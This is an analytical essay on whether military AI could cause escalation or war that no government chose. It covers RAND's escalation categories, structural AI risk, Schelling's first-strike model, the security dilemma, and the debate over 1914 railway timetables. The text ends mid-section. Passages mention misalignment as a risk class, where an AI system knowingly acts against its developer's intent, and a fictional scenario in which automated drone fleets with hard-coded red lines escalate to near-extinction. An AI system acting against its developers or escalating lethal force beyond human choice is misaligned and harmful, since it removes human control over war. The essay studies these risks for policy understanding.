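# Structural and intentional risk in military AI: can escalation happen without anyone choosing it?

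## Deliberate, inadvertent, accidental and structural escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Strategists have mostly studied it as something governments do, or threaten to do, to each other. Armed forces are now handing parts of detection, planning and firing to artificial intelligence (AI), which has revived an old worry that a conflict could grow through a malfunction, a misreading or machines reacting to machines, without any government having chosen it. How far that can happen depends a good deal on what "chosen" means.

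Suppose two states dispute a strait and patrol it with armed drones. One night a northern drone shoots down a southern one, and by morning the southern navy has sunk a northern patrol boat in reply. The escalation was deliberate if a northern admiral ordered the shot to show that the strait was closed, knowing that the south would see it as an escalation. It was inadvertent if the admiral ordered the shot but thought of drones as cheap equipment and didn't know that the southern government treats an attack on one as an attack on its forces. It was accidental if nobody ordered the shot and the drone's software fired because it mistook a turning aircraft for an incoming missile.

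Structural risk can be present in any of these findings, because the term describes what made the shot likely, whatever the admiral intended. Suppose both navies have learned that the drone that fires second is usually the one lost, so both have cut the time for checking a target to about a second. Replacing the admiral or repairing the software would leave the strait roughly as dangerous as before, because the next admiral would face the same incentives.

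### What the actor intended

The terms for classifying escalation by intent come from Cold War strategy. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) is a standard account of them. Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote it for the US Air Force after uncontrolled escalation in a war game surprised both players and controllers. They argue that a conflict escalates when it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant, and that thresholds exist only in the participants' minds. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the choice of weapon as a major escalation.

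Newer weapons make escalation thresholds harder to guess. Lin-Greenberg (2023), in *Evaluating Escalation*, argues that drones and cyber operations have made escalation harder to measure, and proposes a framework based on the means a state uses. Two governments can, without realizing it, disagree about whether shooting down an uncrewed aircraft counts as an attack.

*Deliberate escalation* is escalation that an actor intends and knows to be escalation. It may not go as planned. For example, Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War to break the deadlock of the trenches, but the deadlock continued.

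*Inadvertent escalation* happens when one side acts intentionally but does not expect the other to see the act as escalation. RAND's leading example is Korea in 1950. United Nations forces drove north and China intervened, a possibility that people on the UN side had raised and dismissed. Beijing had tried to signal its intentions, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message.

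*Accidental escalation* comes from an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction, a mistaken engagement or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940, for example, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. RAND also counts as accidental some actions that soldiers take on purpose, when their orders are unclear, when they ignore their orders, or when their unit follows a standard procedure that national leaders have never reviewed.

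These distinctions matter because different kinds of escalation call for different preventive measures. A government can deter deliberate escalation by threatening to punish it or make it useless. Threats do not deter inadvertent escalation, because a government that escalates inadvertently does not know it is doing so. It needs information about where the other side's thresholds lie. Reliable equipment, training and rules of engagement help prevent accidental escalation. Writers on AI do not always distinguish these terms. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), for instance, describes autonomous systems that misidentify their targets as a source of "inadvertent" escalation. Under RAND's definitions this is accidental escalation, and clearer signalling between governments would do little to prevent it.

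Morgan and his colleagues call the three mechanisms ideal types and expect real cases to mix them. The Royal Air Force deliberately raided Berlin the night after the stray bombs of August 1940, and the raid contributed to Germany's decision, also deliberate, to begin the Blitz. A leader who retaliates for an attack that never took place acts deliberately but because of an error. It usually makes more sense to classify each step than to ask whether the whole sequence was an accident.

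In *AI and International Security* (2023), Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research applies the same three terms to AI and likewise warns that the categories are not mutually exclusive. She also raises a case that does not fit well into any of them. An AI system may work exactly as it should and still do something very different from what a commander would have done in the same situation. Nothing has malfunctioned, no commander has misjudged the enemy, and nobody decided on that particular act.

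### What made the act likely

By 2019 most discussion of AI risk sorted harms into misuse, where a person uses the technology for bad ends, and accident, where the system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the tool or the system that failed. Policy then targets that step too, through ethics guidelines, better engineering and punishment for culprits. Often the chain is much longer. Even a technology that works perfectly can change what sensible people have reason to do, well before anyone does anything wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables, on one contested reading, pushed governments towards all-or-nothing mobilisation.

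Their list of things to look for comes close to describing the drone strait. The questions are whether the technology makes defensive moves hard to tell from offensive ones, adds to uncertainty or misunderstanding, lets an actor trade safety for performance, or makes a contest look winner-take-all.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use counterfactuals to distinguish the structural view of risk from the misuse and accident views. Someone worried about misuse imagines that a malicious person had better motives or no access to the technology, while someone worried about accidents imagines a more careful engineer. Both assume that changing one agent would greatly reduce the chance of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that in many situations this would hardly change the level of risk. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which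 event set it off.

The test is useful but less precise than it looks. The southern state could remove the risk of a drone duel on its own by withdrawing its drones. Presumably the test applies only to better conduct by an agent that stays in the contest, with the same interests and the same rival. The number of agents also matters. Any of the many skiers on a mountainside might start an avalanche, but a strait has only two navies, so a change in one is a change in half the system. Structural risk between two rivals will therefore nearly always be a matter of degree.

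AI can change the strategic environment as well as be shaped by it. Better data processing might let one state track another's missiles and submarines, and the fear of losing those weapons could push even a defensive government to strike early in a crisis. Even if the fighting that followed involved no AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would still say that AI had raised the risk of nuclear war. They add that the plausibility of the scenario "remains to be seen", which is fair, since in 2019 they were proposing a mechanism and had no measurements.

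Existing pressures also shape how people build and use AI. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision software, but engineers had switched off the brake because they feared that jerky braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Competition could similarly push states to build autonomous weapons. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would go down that path only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Two states could both hold this restrained policy and build nothing, but a mistaken belief about the other side's programme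 would be enough to start both of them building.

The one-agent test has since appeared in the technical literature. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, divides severe AI risks into misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise when several people, organisations or systems interact, and that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The paper leaves these risks out of its scope on the ground that they often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the vast majority of AI safety research has dealt with a single system rather than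 with interactions between systems.

### The quarrel over the categories

Not everyone thinks these categories help. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that "accident" excuses developers for dangers they should have foreseen, and that "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. He thinks almost nobody wants that, and that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little more risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

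Several readers defended the old words. Steven Byrnes replied that people are often blamed for accidents, and that the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later lead author on the DeepMind paper, thought "structural" was the more forgiving term. He argued that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or firm was in the wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point, but answered that talk of accidents leads people to ask developers to take more care and to overlook the incentives against doing so.

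Part of this is an argument about connotation, which evidence cannot settle. The objection to treating accident and misuse as the only two options still holds, and Byrnes agreed with it. He gave the example of a war with advanced AI on both sides that wipes out the human bystanders. The generals used their systems to win, as they intended, and the systems followed their instructions, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes the outcome.

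Criminal law also has a scale, which runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about) to true accident. An admiral who cuts the drone's checking time to a second, knowing that it will eventually shoot the wrong thing, is reckless. RAND's vocabulary is weak here because "accidental escalation" covers both his case and true accidents such as a lightning strike.

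The other standing objection is that the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, answers it by treating structure as a perspective that can be applied to any risk. On that view, the Uber crash is partly an accident and partly a product of incentives, and it makes no sense to ask what share of all AI risk is structural. In a later comment, the post's author went further and doubted that the categories were worth the trouble. The comment argues that failures can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that nobody can say how much incompetence makes a case mostly an accident. Shah and colleagues concede that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, but keep them because each tends to call for a different remedy.

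That defence seems right, and a tidier scheme would not obviously do better. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) covers every case with a decision tree that sorts harms by whose actions led to them, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. But the paper notes that a complete scheme is not necessarily useful, since sorting harms by whether they fell on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

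### The war, the shot and the rule

Specifying what was intended resolves much of the disagreement about whether anyone "intended" an outcome. A leader can choose a war, and a leader or a sailor can choose a single forceful act. A government can also choose a *standing rule*, which is an instruction, set in advance in software or orders, for how a force will respond to a later event.

Different kinds of military AI affect different human choices. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, so people choose the rule it follows rather than each shot. A *decision-support system* analyses information or proposes options while a person formally decides. By April 2023 the software company Palantir was demonstrating battle-management software built around large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that could suggest courses of action.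 The person still chooses the act, but software supplies the options and the picture of the battlefield, and Puscas notes that people under stress may trust such systems more than they should. *Early-warning systems* sift sensor data for signs of an attack, which shapes what leaders believe has already happened to them, though the systems choose neither the act nor the rule.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine states that hard-code "red lines" into huge drone fleets, partly to look tough in negotiations. One fleet crosses a line, and the other automatically counterattacks with too much force. That crosses a deeper line, and the exchange grows into a war that kills almost everyone. They classify this as intentional killing, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who means to shoot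 one person but kills others is still a murderer. That may be right for assigning guilt, but it obscures the fact that the leaders chose rules that would kill without anyone choosing the war. The leaders also chose to let the machines continue when they wanted to stop, because reversing course was difficult and would make them look weak at home. The scenario is fiction meant to show how such a war could happen, and it gives no reason to think one is likely.

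A single act can escalate a conflict without anyone choosing escalation, as the stray bombs of 1940 show. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that escalation could also occur without any AI deciding on conflict, through a combination of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond.

It is much less clear whether war itself can start without anyone choosing it. MIT's *Wars Are Not Accidents* accepts that incidents can escalate a crisis, but finds few wars in history that began without policymakers' authorisation. Policymakers can, however, authorise a war they badly wanted to avoid.

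Somebody usually chose the standing rule, by writing it or signing it. The exception is a system that learned its behaviour from data. An official approved its deployment, but the machine may follow a rule that nobody has ever read.

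## Crisis-stability theory: how two defensive states can reach war

In the late 1950s, strategists developed a theory of how two governments that both want peace can still end up attacking each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were then building nuclear forces that a surprise attack might destroy, and each had to wonder whether the other would try. The theory centres on *crisis stability*, the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Most arguments about whether military AI makes war more or less likely concern one of the theory's terms.

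### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could end up fighting because of what they expect of each other. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder expects *him* to shoot, and so on.

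Schelling assumes that surprise brings an advantage, but that each side would still prefer no war to a successful surprise attack of its own. Neither has any reason to attack except the possibility that the other will.

The two states that dispute the drone strait can take the place of the householder and the burglar. Suppose each has missiles that could destroy many of the other's, and each must decide whether to strike or hold back without knowing the other's choice. If both hold back, neither loses anything. If only one strikes, the attacker loses *a*, say 20, because even a successful attack means losing lives, money and allies. The state that held back loses *b*, say 100. If both strike, each loses *c*, say 60.

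Both states lose least if they stay at peace. But suppose the north puts the chance of a southern attack at *p*. Its expected loss is *pb* if it holds back and *pc* + (1 − *p*)*a* if it strikes. Striking has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b* − *c*), which with these numbers is 20/60, or one third. At a 30 per cent chance of attack, the expected loss is 30 from holding back and 32 from striking, so the north waits. At 40 per cent, it is 40 from holding back and 36 from striking, so the north strikes.

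The formula compares two possible mistakes. A state that attacks a rival that would have held back loses *a*. A state that waits while its rival attacks loses *b* − *c* more than if it had attacked too. Schelling gives the same comparison in a footnote. Making war more terrible therefore does not necessarily make it less likely, since adding a thousand to both *b* and *c* would leave the threshold at one third. A large penalty for striking first, or a small one for waiting, makes a crisis more stable.

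| Situation | *a* | *b* | *c* | Strike if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 100 | 60 | 33% |
| A first strike becomes cheaper | 10 | 100 | 60 | 20% |
| The state's own forces are better protected | 20 | 70 | 60 | 67% |
| Either side can retaliate, whoever strikes first | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98% |

The last row is what strategists call stable deterrence. Schelling distinguished a balance in which either side can obliterate the other from one in which both can do so *no matter who strikes first*, and thought only the second was stable. The ability to hit back after an attack is called a second-strike capability.

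### How one side's fear feeds the other's

Schelling tried to build a model in which rational players' small suspicions compound, with each side's fear raising the other's until somebody shoots. His first attempts failed, although it seems obvious that suspicions should compound this way.

He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking against its own interest, because its leader is irrational, because it secretly prefers war, or because somebody launches the force by mistake. Both sides know both chances. Fear of attack then either adds nothing to the risk or makes war certain. In the strait, if each chance is 20 per cent, each government sees that this is below its threshold of one third, holds back, and knows that the other will do the same, so only the original 20 per cent chances remain. If the southern chance is 40 per cent, the north strikes in self-defence, the south foresees this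 and strikes too, and war is certain.

This all-or-nothing result sharpens Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test for structural risk. If only the south's chance of a mistaken attack is over the threshold, making southern forces more reliable removes the north's reason to strike. If both sides' chances are 40 per cent, war still breaks out even if the north cuts its own to zero, because the north still fears the south.

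The spiral does appear when fear changes how likely a side is to attack, and not just whether it decides to. A nervous burglar who doesn't calculate becomes more likely to shoot. The householder sees this and becomes more likely to shoot too, which makes the burglar more dangerous still. A government that decides by vote can behave similarly, because a greater danger persuades more members to vote for an attack, and the result may depend on who is absent that day.

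Schelling's third route matters most for machines. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid will demand less evidence before it "retaliates". This adjustment is sensible, but it raises the chance of attacking a rival that has done nothing, which gives the rival a reason to make the same adjustment.

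The risk of war depends heavily on how strongly each side reacts to the other, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each side starts with a 5 per cent chance of attacking on a false alarm, and adds to that half a percentage point for every point it sees in the other side's chance of attacking. The chances rise to 7.5 per cent, then 8.75, and settle at 10. If each side adds nine-tenths of a point instead, the chances climb towards 50 per cent and pass one third after ten rounds. Once they pass one third, even a leader who sees no false alarm has a reason to strike.

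Both sides would be safer if they demanded more evidence before attacking. In the symmetrical version of his model, Schelling found that two states restricted to identical warning systems would do best to agree to have none. He also saw that such a bargain would be hard to keep, because a foreign inspector cannot see how long an officer will wait to be sure or how much doubt a government will accept in an emergency.

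### Where the suspicion comes from

Schelling's game takes the players' payoffs and suspicions as given. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) examined what produces them. The *security dilemma* is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbours. But Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough to do that could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended.

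When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and trade already were to the Royal Navy.

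Jervis compares the problem to Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters will all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but one may chase a rabbit if he suspects another is about to. The first-strike game has the same structure. Both states most prefer mutual restraint, but either may strike if it suspects the other is about to. Jervis thought the strongest driver was the harm a state suffers when it alone cooperates, which is *b* in the game. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other side does.

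It may seem odd, but this suggests that a state should make its enemy safer. Some American analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. Soviet leaders would then have less reason to strike early in a crisis, and American leaders would have less reason to fear such a strike. Jervis admits that a state that protects its rival loses some of its power to coerce it, and that the rival may use this protection to commit aggression elsewhere.

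Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In 1914 each continental army believed that moving first would let it disrupt its enemy's mobilisation, and knew that its enemy believed the same. Nobody thought this about fleets, because submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected them, so at the start of the war the navies prepared to defend while the armies attacked.

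The armies were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. The losses in the first-strike game are therefore the losses leaders believe they face, and a new weapon that only seems to make a first strike less damaging to the attacker can lower the threshold for striking even if it doesn't work at all.

Leaders also misjudge how other states see them. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that the treaty founding NATO was aimed only at armed aggression, and implied that any country that objected to it had a guilty conscience. A government that thinks its own peaceful purpose is obvious will read a rival's defensive build-up as proof of hostility. But Jervis also recognizes the opposite error. British leaders who blamed the First World War on this kind of misunderstanding were too ready to believe that Hitler's grievances were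 limited. The theory describes what happens between two defensive states, and a government in a crisis doesn't know whether its rival is defensive.

### Posen's three causes

Barry Posen of MIT studied the pressures that arise once a conventional war has begun. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), he warned that such a war could drive leaders towards decisions "they neither intend nor wish to make". In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), he argued that nuclear escalation could naturally accompany ordinary fighting on land, at sea or in the air, without a mindless accident and without anybody preferring it.

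In a war at sea, for example, a navy that hunts enemy submarines to protect its convoys may also sink or trap some that carry nuclear missiles. The enemy's leaders could see this as the first stage of an attack meant to disarm their country. In the terms of the game, the convoy escorts have raised both the enemy's estimate of *p* and the losses it expects from waiting, even though nobody on the escorts' side has considered nuclear war.

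James Johnson, a strategic studies lecturer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, lists Posen's three causes as the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine. All three fit the submarine case. The escorts protect one side by threatening the other, neither government learns for some time which submarines have sunk, and a navy that trains to attack early and far forward will reach this position sooner than one that stays near its convoys.

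Under RAND's definitions, the submarine hunt is inadvertent escalation. If the other government then fires a nuclear weapon rather than lose it, that is deliberate escalation, even though its leaders hate doing it.

Clingendael's *Pathways to Disaster* (2023), a brief on Russia's war against Ukraine, applies a similar list to Russia and finds evidence for all four of its pathways: the security dilemma, the nature of military organisations, the complexity of information, and the mixing of conventional and nuclear weapons and their supporting systems. For example, Russia had been using up missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and NATO's enlargement was bringing the alliance closer to the Kola Peninsula, where Russia bases nuclear-armed submarines. These facts are evidence that Russia was under pressure, but a government can be under pressure for years without giving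 way to it.

### What AI might change

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the US Defense Department, presents the case on both sides. He begins by acknowledging that there is almost no evidence, because states have barely begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear forces. The arguments that follow are therefore theoretical, and the first-strike game is a convenient way to organize them.

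The most serious worry, raised by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, is that AI will find hidden missiles and submarines. Drones could watch mobile missile launchers, and seabed sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Algorithms could combine the results fast enough to follow the targets. If both sides can do this, striking first becomes less dangerous and waiting becomes more dangerous. With *a* at 10 and *b* at 120, the threshold falls from 33 per cent to 14 per cent.

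Horowitz replies that an attacker who can find a launcher may still be unable to destroy it. The attacker would have to track launchers across a large country at once, send their positions to its missiles and hit the launchers before they moved, while the owner tried hard to hide them. Underwater drones have little power and communicate badly, and watching even the known chokepoints would take an enormous number of sensors. This argument seems persuasive for large arsenals with submarines at sea, since a few surviving missiles are enough to keep *a* very high, but less so for a country with a handful of launchers.

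*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an Arms Control Today editorial by the disarmament advocate Daryl Kimball, argues that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgment and that commanders may have to choose from options an algorithm has drawn up. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* similarly argues that having hours to make decisions helped the superpowers keep proxy wars under control. It gives probabilities for the direction of such effects but does not estimate their size.

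A government that expects to lose its missiles quickly may decide to launch them on warning, before the first enemy warhead lands, or may give local commanders authority to fire in advance. Horowitz names both as possible results of faster conventional war. Either policy would make waiting less dangerous for that government, so it would have less need to strike first. But it would also make an attack on a false alarm more likely, which gives the other side a reason to strike first. This is Schelling's trade-off between missing real planes and reacting to seagulls, but with less time to tell which is which.

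Misreading raises *p* directly. An algorithm that watches for missile launches has to learn mostly from simulated attacks because there is no large collection of real ones, and an enemy might learn to fool it. Johnson adds disinformation as another source of misreading, citing false stories that spread after a 2019 terrorist attack in Kashmir and, in his view, helped bring India and Pakistan close to a conflict neither intended. But the attack itself was real and India was in the middle of a heated election, so it is hard to say how much the false stories contributed. Johnson concedes that the effect of such techniques in a nuclear crisis is untested.

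AI could also stabilise a crisis. If software recognises a launch sooner, leaders have a few more minutes to check whether the alarm is real. Uncrewed submarines or bombers that stay out for months might make a small arsenal harder to destroy, though they would have no crew on board to notice a mistake. Horowitz also doubts that armed forces will hand over their most dangerous decisions to software, because they want their weapons to work and leaders dislike having their options limited.

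Even these benefits are not guaranteed. Schelling warned that some improvements in warning technology could lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms, because each would use the improvement to make its system more sensitive. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation*, forces better able to survive an attack may well ease the pressure to escalate, but rivals tend to interpret them in the worst way. With three nuclear powers, a programme that one state directs at a second can also alarm the third.

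Horowitz thinks the outcome depends mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike forces. Confident governments have little reason to gamble on unreliable automation, while a country that feels very vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be tempted. If he is right, the states most inclined to adopt risky AI are those with the most to lose by waiting, whose thresholds for striking first are already low. The AI's errors would also give their rivals more reason to be afraid.

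He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people trust a new technology more than they should. Later they may trust it too little and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. The theory can predict whether each of these changes makes deterrence more or less stable, but nobody has the measurements needed to combine their effects. Confident statements that AI will stabilise or destabilise deterrence therefore go beyond what anyone knows.

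### Choosing a risk instead of a war

Unwanted war is a danger to both sides, but Schelling noticed that a government can also use that danger to put pressure on its opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. He compares it to a man in a rowing boat threatening to tip himself and his companion into the water unless the companion rows. The companion won't believe him. But if the man starts to rock the boat, so that it *might* tip over, the companion has a reason to row.

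Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". The threat has force because the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. He described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where nobody knows exactly when he will slip, rather than a cliff edge where a leader can decide whether to jump. *Brinkmanship* means deliberately stepping onto that slope while roped to an opponent.

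The risk of war accumulates as a confrontation continues. Suppose each day carries a 2 per cent chance of war, independently of the day before. Over 13 days, the length of the Cuban missile crisis, the chance of war is 1 − 0.98¹³, or about 23 per cent. If the opponent gives way after five days, it is under 10 per cent. Schelling's example was a 1 per cent risk of disaster for each week that the enemy refuses to comply, which would reach about 41 per cent over a year. The tactic only makes sense if the other side can end the risk quickly by giving in.

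The element of chance in such a threat comes from ordinary defects of government. Leaders act on incomplete evidence, and sometimes on false alarms. A hurried decision may depend on who is in the room, or an officer with delegated authority may choose differently than the president would have. No government has a firm plan for every contingency. The risk can therefore exist without anyone intending it as a threat, simply because both sides have put their forces on alert. Surviving one crisis does not show that the risk was small.

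On this account, even a small war serves partly to create the risk of a larger one. Western troops too weak to win a local fight over Berlin might still deter a Soviet advance, because any fighting there could escalate beyond either government's control. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) argues that Russia has weakly approximated Schelling's strategy to discourage NATO from increasing its support for Ukraine.

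The same uncertainty can also help prevent war. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) reviews four books that doubt whether nuclear weapons have done much to calm great-power rivalry, but still finds in them the idea that fear of inadvertent escalation discourages war. This complicates the case against military AI, because a faster and less predictable battlefield might make leaders more careful, though only if they notice the risk. Schelling defined brinkmanship as the creation of a *recognisable* risk. If software makes it easier to slide into war in a way that neither government understands, the danger will grow without making either more cautious. Automated nuclear threats, which researchers have tested in wargames, are meant to make the risk impossible to miss.

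If a leader accepts a 2 per cent daily risk of war and war breaks out on the ninth day, he chose to risk war without choosing the war itself. He was reckless in the same sense as the admiral who cuts a drone's checking time to one second.

### Somebody still decides to strike

In the first-strike game, neither state wants war, but a person in authority still authorises it. At a 40 per cent chance of attack, the northern government prefers peace but fears it cannot have it, so it gives an order to fire. It could have waited, and by its own estimate waiting would have been only slightly worse, with an expected loss of 40, compared with 36 for firing.

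Schelling's model treats the chance that somebody launches the force by mistake as a number the players start with. It shows how that chance can give a sane government a reason to attack, but it does not explain how the mistake would happen or how common it is. Schelling knew of this gap, and in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) he complained that analysts had left accidental war to novelists, who had at least been more explicit about how it might come about.

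The game also leaves out most of what leaders do in a crisis, such as telephoning each other, dispersing their forces or waiting another hour. Schelling remarked that if the householder and the burglar could talk and check that they understood each other, they could agree not to shoot and neither would gain by cheating. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, he also assured Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew it could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis reads this as an attempt to remove any American reason for a defensive first strike, which in the game means lowering *p*.

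No government can know *p* to within ten percentage points, so a leader who strikes at "40 per cent" is acting on a guess. Wars have rarely begun because one side struck to forestall an attack it thought was imminent. Perhaps leaders usually expect to lose far more than 20 by striking first, or perhaps they nearly always find something else to try first.

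## Historians on whether any war began without a decision to fight

The First World War is the usual example of a war that nobody chose. In the last week of July 1914 Europe's governments were still exchanging proposals for a settlement, and by 4 August five great powers were at war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took their railway example from this account of the war. If the account is wrong, the worry about military AI loses its best-known precedent.

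Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, describes accidental war as a crisis that spirals out of control until war breaks out, although nobody has decided to go to war. This is a narrower idea than accidental escalation, which can occur in a war that governments have already decided to fight, as when German crews bombed London by mistake in 1940. Quackenbush points out that theories of deterrence and bargaining still rely on the idea of accidental war, although modern research suggests that the leaders of 1914 made deliberate choices.

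### The last days of July 1914

A Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, secured Germany's promise of support, and on 23 July sent Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour deadline. Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector, and France had an alliance with Russia.

To *mobilise*, a government called up its reservists and sent them to the frontier by rail, which took days and followed a timetable that staff officers had drawn up in peacetime. Herwig (2011), in *Military Doomsday Machine*, quotes the French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, warning his cabinet on 31 July that France would lose fifteen to twenty kilometres of territory for each day it delayed. Germany also had reason to hurry, because its war plan, the Schlieffen Plan, relied on Russia being slow. Most of the German army would defeat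 France in the west, then turn east to meet the Russians, so every day that Russia prepared while Germany waited made the plan less likely to work. The opening moves also included seizing the Belgian city of Liège, so Germany could not mobilise fully and then wait, as Russia could.

Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) disagree in *New Light on 1914?* about who was to blame, but the historian Marc Trachtenberg's essay there makes the order of events fairly clear. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided to stand by Serbia even if it meant war, and began secret preparations that would let it mobilise faster. On 27 July the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, told the German ambassador that there must be a way to give Serbia its "deserved lesson" and still respect its sovereign rights. At about the same time he cabled Paris that Russia would reject any pressure for moderation. German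 intelligence noticed the preparations, and on 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, warned that the military situation was worsening daily. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia that same day.

On 29 July Russia announced a partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary only. Tsar Nicholas II had also approved a general mobilisation, which would also cover the German border, but he cancelled it that evening. The next day his advisers persuaded him to order it after all. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August, after German troops had entered Belgium.

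### Timetables and ministers

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". On this view, once one country's trains were moving, its rivals had to send theirs or fall behind. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, compares dispatching the first train to pressing a nuclear button. Taylor drew a roughly similar parallel in *War by Time-Table* (1969), where he found "a contemporary moral" in the failure of deterrence. Each power had hoped that its readiness to mobilise would frighten the others into backing down.

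If Taylor was right, the mobilisation plans were standing rules that turned a Balkan quarrel into a European war that no government chose. David Lloyd George, Britain's wartime prime minister, similarly claimed in 1920 that nobody in charge had quite meant war and that the statesmen had "staggered and stumbled" into it.

Herwig calls the timetable argument specious. He argues that no more than about a dozen men in each capital made the decision, and that the generals' pleas for mobilisation had no effect until the politicians had decided on war. Alliances did not force any country to fight either. Italy had a treaty with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but its leaders judged that Austria had provoked the war and declared Italy neutral. In London, a resolute minority of the cabinet had to win over a reluctant majority. Nicholas II and the German emperor, Wilhelm II, both said no to war during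 the crisis before other men persuaded them to change their minds.

Herwig probably goes too far in the other direction. On 1 August Wilhelm II heard a mistaken report that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The timetable therefore ruled out a war against Russia alone, which the emperor would have preferred. But he still held back the troops who were about to enter Luxembourg, and they waited some hours until London corrected the report. The railway plans made hesitation risky, but someone with authority could still interrupt them.

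### Trachtenberg's case against a loss of control

Trachtenberg disputes a well-known version of the railway argument from Barbara Tuchman's history of August 1914. Tuchman wrote that the heads of state tried to back away from the brink, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Trachtenberg thinks such claims have always appealed to people because they clear political leaders in every country of blame.

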